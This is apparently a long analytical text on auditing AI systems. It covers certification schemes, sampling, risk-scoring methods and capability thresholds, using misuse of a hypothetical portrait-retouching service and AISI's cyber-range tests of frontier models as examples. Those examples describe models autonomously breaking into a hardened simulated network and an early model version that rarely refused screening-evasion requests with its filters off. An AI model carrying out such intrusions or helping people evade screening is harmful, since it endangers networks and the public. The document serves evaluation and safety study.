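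### Design and operation

A control is well designed if it would achieve its purpose when staff follow it. It operates effectively if staff did follow it throughout the audit period. Suppose the retouching company requires two employees to approve any access to its photo store. The control is poorly designed if one person can open a second staff account and give both approvals. If the software prevents this but staff share passwords during the wedding season, the control is well designed but does not operate effectively.

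An auditor can often judge a control's design by reading the rule and following one example through, but needs records from across the audit period to judge how the control operated.

This is why SOC 2 reports, which independent accountants write about a service company's controls, come in two types. A Type I report covers the controls' design on a single date, and a Type II report also covers how they operated over a period, usually three to twelve months. If the retouching company introduced its two-person rule last week, it could still get a favourable Type I report today.

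ISO/IEC 42001 makes a similar division. It is a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI. Stage 1 of a certification audit covers documents and design, and Stage 2 covers how the management system works in practice, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The certificate lasts three years, with smaller audits during that period.

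### Sixty abuse reports

Suppose the retouching company received 1,200 abuse reports between January and June. Its policy gives staff 48 hours to review each report and either act on it or record why they did not. The auditor checks the company's list against the support desk's inbox, then draws 60 reports at random, because the company could choose only reports it had handled well. Staff handled 57 of the 60 on time.

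That is 95% of the sample. The 95% confidence interval for all 1,200 reports runs from about 86% to 99%, so between 12 and 167 reports were probably late.

Whether this counts as conformity depends on the criterion. The policy promises 48 hours for every report, so the three late ones are a nonconformity, probably a minor one. If the company had promised to handle only 90% of reports on time, 57 out of 60 would exceed the target, but a company whose true rate was exactly 90% would do at least this well in about 14% of samples. An auditor who wants more certainty needs a larger sample.

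The auditor should also look at when the three late reports arrived. Suppose all three came in at a weekend, as did only nine of the 60 reports in the sample. Chance alone would put all three among those nine in about one in 400 samples, so the likelier explanation is that nobody reads reports on Saturdays and Sundays. That would be a fault in the design of the control, because a woman who reports an altered picture of herself on a Friday night could wait until Monday for anyone to read her report.

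The sample is fairly good evidence that the control mostly operated, but it doesn't show how often misuse succeeds, because the auditor sampled reports and much successful misuse is never reported. A woman may not know that her colleague altered a photo of her to make her appear nude. A bank that discovers a forged identity photograph usually can't tell which service altered it.

Suppose customers try 2,000 times in those six months to make nude pictures of other people. If the filters stop 99% of the attempts, 20 succeed, compared with 1,800 if the filters stop only 10%. The staff could handle 95% of the reports on time in either case.

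Meeting deadlines also doesn't show that reports were handled well. An employee who closed every report within a minute as "no violation" would meet every deadline. The auditor can catch this by reading the decisions, but they cover only people who complained. To find out how often misuse succeeds, someone has to attempt it under controlled conditions, as the red-team testers do with volunteers' portraits.

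### What the main schemes require

ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known standard for managing information security, is mainly about protecting information. Its risk assessment covers the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the forger causes none of these. Control 8.29 in its annex requires security testing during development but lets the company choose the tests. Control 5.10 requires rules on "acceptable use", but these cover how people use the company's own information and equipment, not what customers do with their finished portraits.

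SOC 2 has a similar gap. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The criteria mention penetration testing as one way to evaluate controls, but don't require it. The company also writes its own controls to meet the criteria, so it could include one against forgery but isn't required to.

ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer to covering malicious use. Clause 6.1.4 requires the company to assess how both intended use and foreseeable misuse of a system could affect individuals, groups and societies. Control A.8.3 requires a way for outsiders to report adverse impacts, which would give the auditor a reason to look at the 60 abuse reports. Control A.6.2.4 requires measures to verify and validate the system but lets the company specify them, and the standard does not explicitly require adversarial testing. The retouching company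 could therefore describe the forger in its impact assessment, never test whether its system can be used for forgery, and quite possibly still conform.

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets rules for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It covers their impartiality, their staff's competence and how much time they must spend on an audit. Better auditors may ask harder questions about an impact assessment, but the rules do not add any tests to ISO/IEC 42001.

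The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is harder to classify because its requirements differ from its instructions to auditors. Control AIS-05 requires a testing strategy but does not mention adversaries. The guidelines for auditing model providers tell the auditor to make sure that adversarial testing, including testing for misuse, takes place. Similarly, controls AIS-09 and AIS-10 require a company to check or block harmful inputs and outputs, but only the guidelines call for regular red teaming. A company that had read only the controls might reasonably object if an auditor recorded a nonconformity for a missing test that the controls do not mention.

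If the retouching company rents its image model, it is an application provider under this scheme. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tell auditors to check whether anyone has audited the AI features for exposure to risks such as misuse. The companion *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* recommend that independent assessments include adversarial testing "where applicable". Under both documents, the auditor mostly reads the results of tests that other people ran.

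AIUC-1 has the firmest testing requirements of the five. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 as a certification for AI agents, with more than 50 controls. It doesn't define "AI agent", as Zeltser points out, so the retouching company could perhaps decide that its service is one. LatticeFlow AI's list of the controls includes adversarial testing by qualified third parties (B001) and third-party testing for harmful outputs at least every three months (C010). Another control requires third parties to test an agent's use of software tools every three months, according to *Third-party testing of tool calls* on myctrl.tools, a website that reproduces the text of such schemes. That control applies only to systems with automation capabilities, which the retouching service may not have.

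Other parts of AIUC-1 rely much more on documents. Control E010 requires an acceptable use policy that forbids harmful uses, tools that detect violations, and a warning to users who break the rules. myctrl.tools' *Establish AI acceptable use policy* lists a screenshot of code, a configuration or a monitoring system as the typical evidence for detection. A screenshot can prove that the retouching company has a nudity filter, but not that the filter catches anything. E010 lists regular reviews of effectiveness and tracking each violation until someone resolves it as supplemental.

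The controls on harm to society are looser still. A company must "implement or document" its guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society, and tells buyers to ask what testing supports them.

| Scheme | Adversarial testing | What it requires on malicious use |
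|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Not by name; some security testing | Nothing specific to customers' misuse |
| SOC 2 | Optional | Nothing specific to customers' misuse |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not by name | An impact assessment that covers foreseeable misuse |
| AI Controls Matrix | In the audit guidelines, not in the controls examined here | Checks on harmful inputs and outputs |
| AIUC-1 | Required, by third parties | A policy, detection of violations and tests for harmful outputs |

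Even AIUC-1's quarterly tests for harmful outputs might miss the forger, since his finished picture looks harmless.

### Machine-readable evidence

Policies and screenshots are slow to check and fairly easy to fake. An alternative is machine-readable evidence, which software produces in a fixed format so that other software can check it. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), developed at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

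AIRS developed from a simpler "bill of materials" that listed a model's components, training data and licences. Many entries depended on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, filling in the form by hand took too much work, and a complete form did not mean that anyone understood the model's security. AIRS therefore replaces many of the written answers with automatic scans and organises the results into 41 fields.

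One field holds a hash of each model file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the file changes. Nathanson and colleagues tested the method on a compressed version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. The scanner blocked a file in a format that can run hidden code, and it rejected a copy of a model file with one byte changed.

Hashes would be useful at the retouching company if it holds its own model files. An auditor could use them to confirm in December that the live site runs the same image model the red team tested in June. But a model's hash covers only the model, so the auditor could not tell from it whether someone had since relaxed the nudity filter.

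AIRS is much less reliable when it tests how a model behaves. In a small trial, a probe that looks for signs of contaminated data scored 0.646, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. At that score, it would rank a contaminated item and a clean one in the wrong order more than a third of the time. Nathanson and colleagues recommend using such probes to decide what to investigate further, not to accept or reject a model.

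The method also covers only text models and leaves out abuse of the application around the model, such as a banned customer of the retouching service returning with a new email address. Eight of the 41 fields are mandatory, and all eight concern the model's identity or whether it is safe to load. Jailbreak test results are optional, so a company could fill in every mandatory field correctly without recording anything about malicious use.

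### Whether certificates reward paperwork

Critics of certification share Gekker and colleagues' worry about audits that reward paperwork. The breast implants made by the French company PIP are a well-documented example from outside AI. The German certification body TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system and visited it eight times between 1998 and 2008. TÜV Rheinland announced every visit and never inspected the business records or had an implant examined, as the Court of Justice of the European Union recorded in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone.

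The court held that the law then in force imposed no general duty on certifiers to make surprise visits, examine products or read business records, but they did have to act on evidence that a product might not comply. So a certifier could do everything the rules routinely required and still miss a serious fraud. An auditor who reads the retouching company's filter policy but never submits a portrait is in a similar position.

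Controls can fail after certification even when the auditor made no mistake. Assessors certified the US retailer Target against the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, and thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from it before the end of the year. The theft alone doesn't show whether the certification was wrong or the controls met the standard on the day of the assessment but were still too weak.

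The most discussed recent case concerns Delve, a start-up that sells compliance automation software. In *Delve*, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of fabricating evidence and of generating auditors' conclusions for firms that approved them without proper checks. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post from another compliance vendor, describes an analysis of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports whose conclusions had supposedly been written in advance. Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

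The allegations are unproven. *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* finds them specific enough to take seriously but does not verify them. Templates could easily explain why two reports describe a password rule in the same words, but not why a test result was written before the client supplied any evidence. The dates on the drafts and the evidence would therefore be more informative than the wording. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, treats the affair as a sign of a wider gap between reports and practice. This may be right, but unproven claims about one company are weak evidence for it.

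If the allegations are true, the damage goes beyond Delve's clients. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable themselves. Other audits could also repeat the error, because the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to obtain existing SOC 2 and ISO reports as evidence of independent assessment.

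AIUC-1 raises a different concern, about financial incentives, because AIUC writes the scheme, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies it certifies. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified unsafe agents. This is a reasonable answer for harms that lead to claims, but it is weaker when someone uses an AI service to undress a person in a photograph, because a victim who never learns which service altered the photograph cannot claim against anyone.

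Defenders of certification argue that fixed criteria make audits comparable and repeatable. AIUC described its own audits this way in launch material carried by Insurance Journal (2025), and ISO presents ISO/IEC 42006 as making certification consistent. Both have an interest in saying so, but the argument has merit. If every auditor chose their own criteria, a recruitment agency comparing two retouching services could not easily tell whether the better report reflected a safer service or a more lenient auditor.

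The method of Galdon Clavell and colleagues uses the same measurements, severity thresholds and rules for combining results in every audit, while the auditor decides the scope and runs the tests. A fixed structure makes omissions visible. For example, their entry on leaked personal data lists leaks from one customer to another as a known problem but has an empty slot where the test should be. A reader might never notice the missing test in a report that an auditor had organised freely.

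The more specific a scheme's criteria are, the easier it is to compare the services it certifies. Two retouching services can both have an acceptable use policy even if one stops 99% of requests for nude pictures and the other stops 10%, so a certificate based on the policy would not help a customer choose between them. A criterion that required both services to be tested on the same 300 requests and to publish the results would help much more. But companies would be tempted to tune their filters to those requests, so the scheme would have to keep some of them secret and replace them regularly.

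## Turning audit findings into a risk level

Tests and control checks can produce findings that have little in common. At the portrait-retouching service, an auditor might find that small edits can turn one face into another, and that nobody reads abuse reports at weekends. The company needs to know what to fix first, and its customers want to know whether the service is safe enough to use. Both usually ask for a risk level, which is a category or number based on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.

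### Three meanings of "risk level"

"Risk level" can mean the legal class of a system, the severity of one finding, or the residual risk of the whole system. All three can be "high", so they are easy to confuse.

An AI system's legal risk class determines which rules apply to it. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, attaches duties to high-risk ones and leaves most others alone. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) lists four classes, including a "limited risk" class for chatbots and deepfakes, which requires that people be told they are dealing with AI. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) lists only three, because some legal scholars deny that limited risk is a separate level.

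A system's risk class depends mainly on its purpose. Portrait retouching is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a retouching service could have dozens of faults and still not be high-risk. A system that screens job applicants is usually high-risk even if it works perfectly. The ban on intimate images is an exception because it depends partly on the provider's safeguards, so a bad enough nudity filter would make the whole retouching service illegal.

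The severity of a finding is how much harm that one gap could lead to. Residual risk is the risk that remains across the whole system with its controls in place. The retouching service could be in the lowest legal class, have one very severe finding about forged identity photographs, and still have a modest residual risk if the company compares every portrait with the first upload. Whenever an audit report calls something "high", it should therefore say whether it means legal class, severity or residual risk.

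Some governments calculate a system's legal class from a questionnaire. Teams on Canadian federal projects that automate decisions about people must answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, and their answers determine a level from I to IV, according to Irigoyen and colleagues. The method is easy to check, since anyone can see which answers produced the level. But it was designed for government decisions such as immigration and parole, and would not help much in assessing the risk that someone uses a system for forgery.

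### Scores for vulnerabilities

Security teams usually rate single findings with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a flaw in software a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. Version 4.0 came out in 2023, but many teams still use version 3.1, which has a simpler formula. For a flaw that affects only the system containing it, the formula is:

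- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
- exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other four inputs describe where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether another person must act, such as by clicking a link. The score is the sum of the two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero, the score is zero.

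Suppose any customer of the retouching service can open other customers' portraits by changing a number in the web address. The loss of confidentiality is high (0.56), and nothing else is lost, so the impact is 3.60. The attack works over the internet (0.85), is simple (0.77), and needs an ordinary account (0.62) but no help from the victim (0.85), which makes the exploitability 2.84. The total rounds up to 6.5, a "medium" score.

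The forger would score zero on CVSS because he causes no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. CVSS does not apply to him, since he exploits no vulnerability, but a reader who sees a table of CVSS scores that omits forgery could easily conclude that there is no risk of it.

The case of the man who undresses his colleague's picture scores slightly higher. If he gets past the filter, an analyst could count that as a small loss of integrity (0.22), which gives a score of 4.3. However, none of the inputs measures the harm to his colleague. CVSS 4.0 lets analysts include effects on other systems, such as a bank's, and record danger to people, but it defines that danger as physical injury.

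OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, has been developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, the AIVSS, mainly for AI agents. In version 0.5, a draft from 2025, an analyst rates ten properties of the agent, including its autonomy, tool use, memory and unpredictability, at 0, 0.5 or 1. To get the final score, the analyst averages the CVSS score and the sum of these ratings, then multiplies the result by a factor of at most 1 that reflects whether attackers already exploit the flaw.

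The extra ratings make sense for a powerful agent, because a leak matters more if the leaking program can also send emails and spend money. But the retouching service is barely an agent. If its ten ratings add up to 1.5, the leaked portraits score (6.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 4.0, which is lower than the 6.5 they score under CVSS alone. The forger scores 0.75, all of it from the properties of the image model rather than anything he does with it. The formula may change before OWASP finishes the system, so an auditor who uses it should state the version.

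### Matrices and expected harm

To rate misuse of a working function, an auditor needs a method that starts with the harm. The most common is a matrix, in which the auditor scores each risk on about five levels of likelihood and about five of severity, and often multiplies the two scores. A matrix can easily include misuse such as forgery because it doesn't require a flaw in the software.

Expected harm uses the estimates themselves instead of bands. Gasiola and colleagues write it as:

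expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

P(E) is the probability of a harmful event E, s(E) is its severity, and Σ means "add up over all the events".

Suppose a web forum recommends the retouching service as a way to undress people, and customers then make 20,000 attempts a month. If 0.5% succeed, the service produces 100 harmful images a month. If the company improves its filter and only 0.05% succeed, it produces 10. The company can then compare the 90 images it would prevent each month with the cost of the improvement.

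Whether a matrix shows the improvement depends on what the auditor counts as an event. Khlaaf gives an example rating whose "Occasional" band runs from 0.1% to 10%. If the event is "this attempt succeeds", the improved filter moves the risk from that band to a lower one. If the event is "at least one attempt succeeds this month", the probability is over 99.9% with either filter, so the risk stays in the top band.

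Gasiola and colleagues illustrate the same ambiguity with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains on 40% of such days, or that it will rain for 40% of today. They also warn that harms that look rare and mild in a single interaction can add up over many users and a long time. An auditor should therefore describe the event in full, including the period and the number of people it covers.

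### How a matrix can misrank risks

Suppose an auditor uses a matrix with these bands, among others:

| Band | Likelihood in a year | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1–10% | €0.1–1 million |
| 3 | 10–50% | €1–10 million |
| 4 | 50–90% | €10–100 million |

The first risk is a series of small frauds with forged photographs. The auditor puts it at likelihood 3 and severity 3, which gives a score of 9. The second is a single large fraud against several banks, at likelihood 2 and severity 4, which gives 8. The company deals with the small frauds first.

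Suppose the small frauds have an 11% chance of costing €1.1 million, and the large one has a 9% chance of costing €90 million. The expected losses are €0.12 million and €8.1 million, so the large fraud's expected loss is about 67 times as large even though its risk score is lower.

This happens partly because the bands are wide. The expected loss can be anything from €0.1 million to €5 million for a risk at 3 and 3, and from €0.1 million to €10 million for a risk at 2 and 4, so the auditor cannot tell from the scores which is larger. Multiplying the band numbers makes the problem worse. When each band is roughly ten times the one below, the band numbers behave like logarithms, so adding them is closer to multiplying the real quantities. Both risks would then score 6, and the tie would at least prompt the auditor to look more closely.

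Matrices are still useful for sorting a long list quickly, and they don't suggest more precision than the evidence supports. An auditor might sensibly use one for a first pass, then estimate the expected harm for anything near the top. That estimate should include losses to victims and banks. A company with a turnover of €2 million cannot lose €90 million itself, so counting only the company's losses would put the large fraud in a much lower band.

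Gasiola and colleagues point out that when risk is measured by expected harm, an extremely severe harm can count as a minimal risk if its probability is low enough. Many people would reject that result and would spend more to prevent one catastrophe than its expected harm would justify.

An auditor can instead start with severity, setting a minimum and estimating probabilities only for the risks above it. The order affects which risks the auditor studies. At the retouching service, blurred hair is common and trivial, fake nudes are common and severe, and forged identity photographs are rare and severe. An auditor who starts with severity would study the fake nudes and the forgeries. Starting with probability would lead them to study the blurred hair instead of the forgeries.

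| Method | Main inputs | Can it represent misuse of a working function? |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Ease of attack; loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability | No, unless someone also attacks the system |
| AIVSS (version 0.5) | CVSS score; ten properties of an AI agent | Hardly, since it starts from a vulnerability |
| Matrix | Bands for likelihood and severity | Yes, but it can misrank risks |
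| Expected harm | Estimated probability and severity | Yes, if there is evidence for the estimates |
| Capability threshold | Whether a model can do specified dangerous tasks | Yes, but only for the tasks the developer has chosen |

### The AI Act gives no method of calculating risk

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but does not explain how to combine them. In August 2026, Gasiola and colleagues reported that no official text had presented a specific method for calculating risk. They looked at documents ranging from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment to its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices.

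The gap matters because providers do some of the assessment themselves. Under the Act, a provider whose system is on the high-risk list can avoid that classification by arguing that the system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever interpretation gives the lowest risk level. For instance, a company that assigns zero probability to harms it has never observed has an incentive not to look for them.

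Severity is hard to calculate too. The Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and the Commission said in its impact assessment that it could not put a monetary value on the effects on those rights. Courts sometimes put a monetary value on such effects. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad, but this is not a plausible way to value democracy. Gasiola and colleagues prefer to rank harms by how seriously they interfere with a right, which does not require a monetary value.

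On one reading, the EU AI Act implies a method for setting risk levels without stating it. The Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions, regardless of how likely harm is in each case, and only fairly serious uses are eligible for its high-risk list. Probability becomes relevant later, when a provider argues that its own system is harmless. The Act therefore seems to put severity first. A system's purpose also matters. Software that reads employees' emotions at work is illegal unless it is used for medical or safety reasons, although the intrusion is much the same. On this reading, regulators should weigh the harm against the benefits of the purpose, and then weigh the harm a rule would prevent against its drawbacks.

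The argument is plausible but not conclusive. Legislators may have banned live facial recognition because they thought the harm was likely as well as severe, and the text of the law would be the same in that case. Gasiola and colleagues also don't show that any company has hacked its risk level. Their advice to ask for estimates under several interpretations is sound either way. An official formula would make results easier to compare, but it would also give companies a single measure to optimize for.

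### Whether the scores are too subjective

Khlaaf cites several studies to support her claim that threat-scoring frameworks lack academic rigour and produce subjective scores. One of her examples is DREAD, a Microsoft method that rates a threat's damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, often from 0 to 10, and averages the ratings.

Two competent auditors could give the same misuse different DREAD scores. Suppose both rate the use of an AI system to undress a colleague in a picture, and both give 8 for damage, 9 for reproducibility and 9 for exploitability. One gives 1 for affected users, because each picture has one victim, and 5 for discoverability. The other gives 9 for affected users, because anybody with a photograph online could be targeted, and 9 for discoverability, because forums already discuss the method. Their average scores are 6.4 and 8.8.

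Some of this disagreement is avoidable. The auditors could agree beforehand that "affected users" means the expected number of victims in a year, and the red team could measure reproducibility. The auditors could also score the findings independently and publish both sets of scores, so that readers can see how much they differed.

The rest is harder to remove, and perhaps it should stay. Whether 10 undressed pictures are worse than one forged identity card is a question of values that more testing would not answer. Gasiola and colleagues note that courts may consider how the affected person perceives a harm, so subjective experience can be part of what the auditor is measuring. Khlaaf prefers a hazard index from safety engineering, but it also multiplies probability by severity, and somebody has to judge both, so her objection applies to it too. The objection is still a good reason to distrust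 a score published without its inputs.

### Recording uncertainty

A single estimate can look more certain than it is. Suppose the 0.5% success rate comes from 5 successes in 1,000 trials. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.16% to 1.2%, so 20,000 attempts would produce between about 30 and 230 harmful images. The number of attempts is also an estimate. If it could be anywhere from 10,000 to 40,000, the plausible range widens to about 16 to 470 images.

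When no attempts succeed, the estimate depends even more on the analyst's method. The red team's 300 failed requests gave a 95% upper bound of 1% on the success rate, which would mean 200 images a month. Someone who treats the observed rate as the probability would predict none. A Bayesian analyst combines the data with a prior belief. If that belief treats every success rate as equally likely, the expected rate after the test is 1/302, or 0.33%, which means about 66 images.

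All three numbers come from the same test. An auditor could reasonably use the upper bound for severe harms and the middle estimate for mild ones, as long as the company agrees to the rule before the test. The auditor should report the range along with the risk level, and whether the level would change at either end. If it would, more testing is probably worth the money. If the level is "high" at both 30 and 230 images, the company can start repairs without waiting for a better estimate.

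### Counting only the harm the system adds

Some of the 100 images would exist even if the retouching service did not. Suppose 70 of the men who made them would otherwise have used another app. The service then adds 30 images a month rather than 100.

This is usually the right figure for deciding what to do, but companies can abuse it. If ten companies with similar services each subtract the images that people could have made on the other nine, all ten will report that they add very little, even though the total number of images hasn't changed. The ban on intimate images also gives no obvious basis for the subtraction, because it concerns the provider's own safeguards and doesn't mention what competitors allow. An auditor should therefore report both figures, with the evidence for the 70. That evidence is often weak, because few people will tell a researcher what they would have used instead.

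The comparison also goes out of date. Advanced models are most naturally compared with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. AISI tests in 2025 found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, and a later study of progress up to February 2026 found smaller gaps. AISI cautioned that this finding did not predict whether open-weight models would match the frontier's more recent jumps. An assessment of added harm should give its date and name the tools it used for comparison.

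### Combining findings

Companies often want one risk level for the whole system, but the obvious ways to produce it can mislead. Averaging the findings' levels hides the worst one among the mild ones. Using the worst finding's level avoids that, but understates the risk when findings are much worse together than separately.

Suppose the retouching service closes an account after five refused requests, and its filter lets through 0.5% of attempts. A man with one account has about a 2.5% chance of getting a nude picture. But the audit also found that banned customers can return with a new email address. If he makes 200 attempts, his chance rises to 63%. Each finding might look moderate, but together they make success more likely than not. The third finding is that nobody reads abuse reports at weekends, so if he succeeds on a Friday night, the picture has two more days to spread.

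The auditor should therefore use the threat model to rate complete routes to harm, and list the findings that contribute to each. This also avoids counting the same harm twice. Suppose one finding is that the request filter misses 100 cases a month, and another is that the image filter misses the same 100. Together, these failures let through 100 images a month, not 200.

Unlike probabilities, the expected numbers of different harms can simply be added, even if the harms tend to occur together. But the units must match, and faked nude pictures and forged identity cards have no common unit that everyone accepts. It is therefore usually better to report a separate risk level for each kind of harm.

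The developers of the most advanced models already do something like this. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, "High" for biology and chemistry, and "High" for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol received the same ratings except for self-improvement, where it fell below "High", a difference that a single overall level would have hidden.

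### Capability thresholds

Ratings like these depend on capability thresholds, which are descriptions of what a model would have to be able to do before its developer treats it as more dangerous. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI considers a model Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
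2. It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

Neither condition requires the model to malfunction, so thresholds can cover misuse of a function that works as intended. But a threshold covers only the dangers that the developer has written down. None of the three categories above would include the man who makes a fake nude from his colleague's picture. A threshold also measures only one of the inputs to a risk. It leaves out how many people would attempt misuse, how many safeguards they would meet and how much harm they would do.

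OpenAI first said that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, after more tests, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach that level. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them.

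Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results. In Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge at the top level, "Elite". These results leave some doubt about whether Astra could exploit flaws "of all severity levels", as the first condition requires.

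### The UK test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, bears on the second condition. It describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. The range, Zero Energy, was AISI's hardest so far and took five months to design, build and secure. It imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

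*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research domains, each with its own accounts and permissions. Its defences included a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches for attacks on individual machines. The model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login details for the company's domains. It received only the goal of obtaining the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password in the research domain, which would give it control of the Windows systems there.

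AISI had planted a weak route in its earlier ranges for the models to find. It planted none in Zero Energy.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol might have done better with more time or different instructions.

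For comparison, in April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's older range, The Last Ones. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The range's network was small and weakly defended.

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had switched off some Windows protections, including one that guards login secrets, because they did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also let the models pretend to be inside the network, so they could reach protected services as if they had already broken into the outer machines.

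The attack was also harder because the models had no internet access and the network lacked cloud services, old forgotten systems and real users, which often give an attacker a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools, a larger budget or human help could improve on it.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies, with 95% confidence, that it would succeed at least 78% of the time on this range. This figure does not estimate how often it would break into company networks in general, because AISI ran all twelve tests on the same network.

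### What the test implies for the Critical rating

AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Thesis9 connects these results to the second condition, which fits well because the models received only a high-level goal, found their own route and completed the attack on a network that experts had hardened.

The main doubt is how hardened the target was. OpenAI's definition refers to "hardened targets" in the plural, and a network with missing updates, a misconfigured router and no security staff is a rather lenient example. On its own, the test would be weak evidence. Together with the browser and operating-system flaws, it makes the rating hard to dispute, and OpenAI most needs to avoid rating such a model too low.

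AISI tested both models with their cyber safeguards off. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do without safeguards, so this doesn't weaken the evidence for the rating. But AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results don't reflect performance with the safeguards on, as they are in public use. OpenAI told The Guardian that it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and with extra vetting for people who want broader access. The residual risk depends on how well those measures work, which Zero Energy did not test.

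AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test doesn't show how much harm they add. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure suggests that people could not have got the same help from OpenAI's previous model.

### Biology

The evidence about biology is much less direct. Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon and a higher one for novel kinds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats that model as reaching the lower threshold. In November, it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in capability before it happened.

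That doubt is reasonable because the two kinds of judgement rest on different evidence. Testers can run a model through an entire simulated cyberattack for $168, and if it succeeds, it has the capability. They can't ask a model to make a new biological weapon to see whether it works, so they rely on written questions, parts of the task and slow laboratory trials with volunteers. When a model falls short on these, it may lack the capability, or the tests may have missed it. The cyber rating is therefore better supported than the biology one, though Anthropic may well be right about Mythos 5.2.

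A biology test of GPT-6.2 Astra also illustrates why a report needs to list capability level and residual risk separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct step change in the model's biological capabilities. But with the separate filtering programs switched off, an early version rarely refused requests related to evading screening, unlike earlier models. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout. The fault was therefore in one layer of protection, and fixing it reduced the residual risk without making the model less capable.

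### Who may accept residual risk

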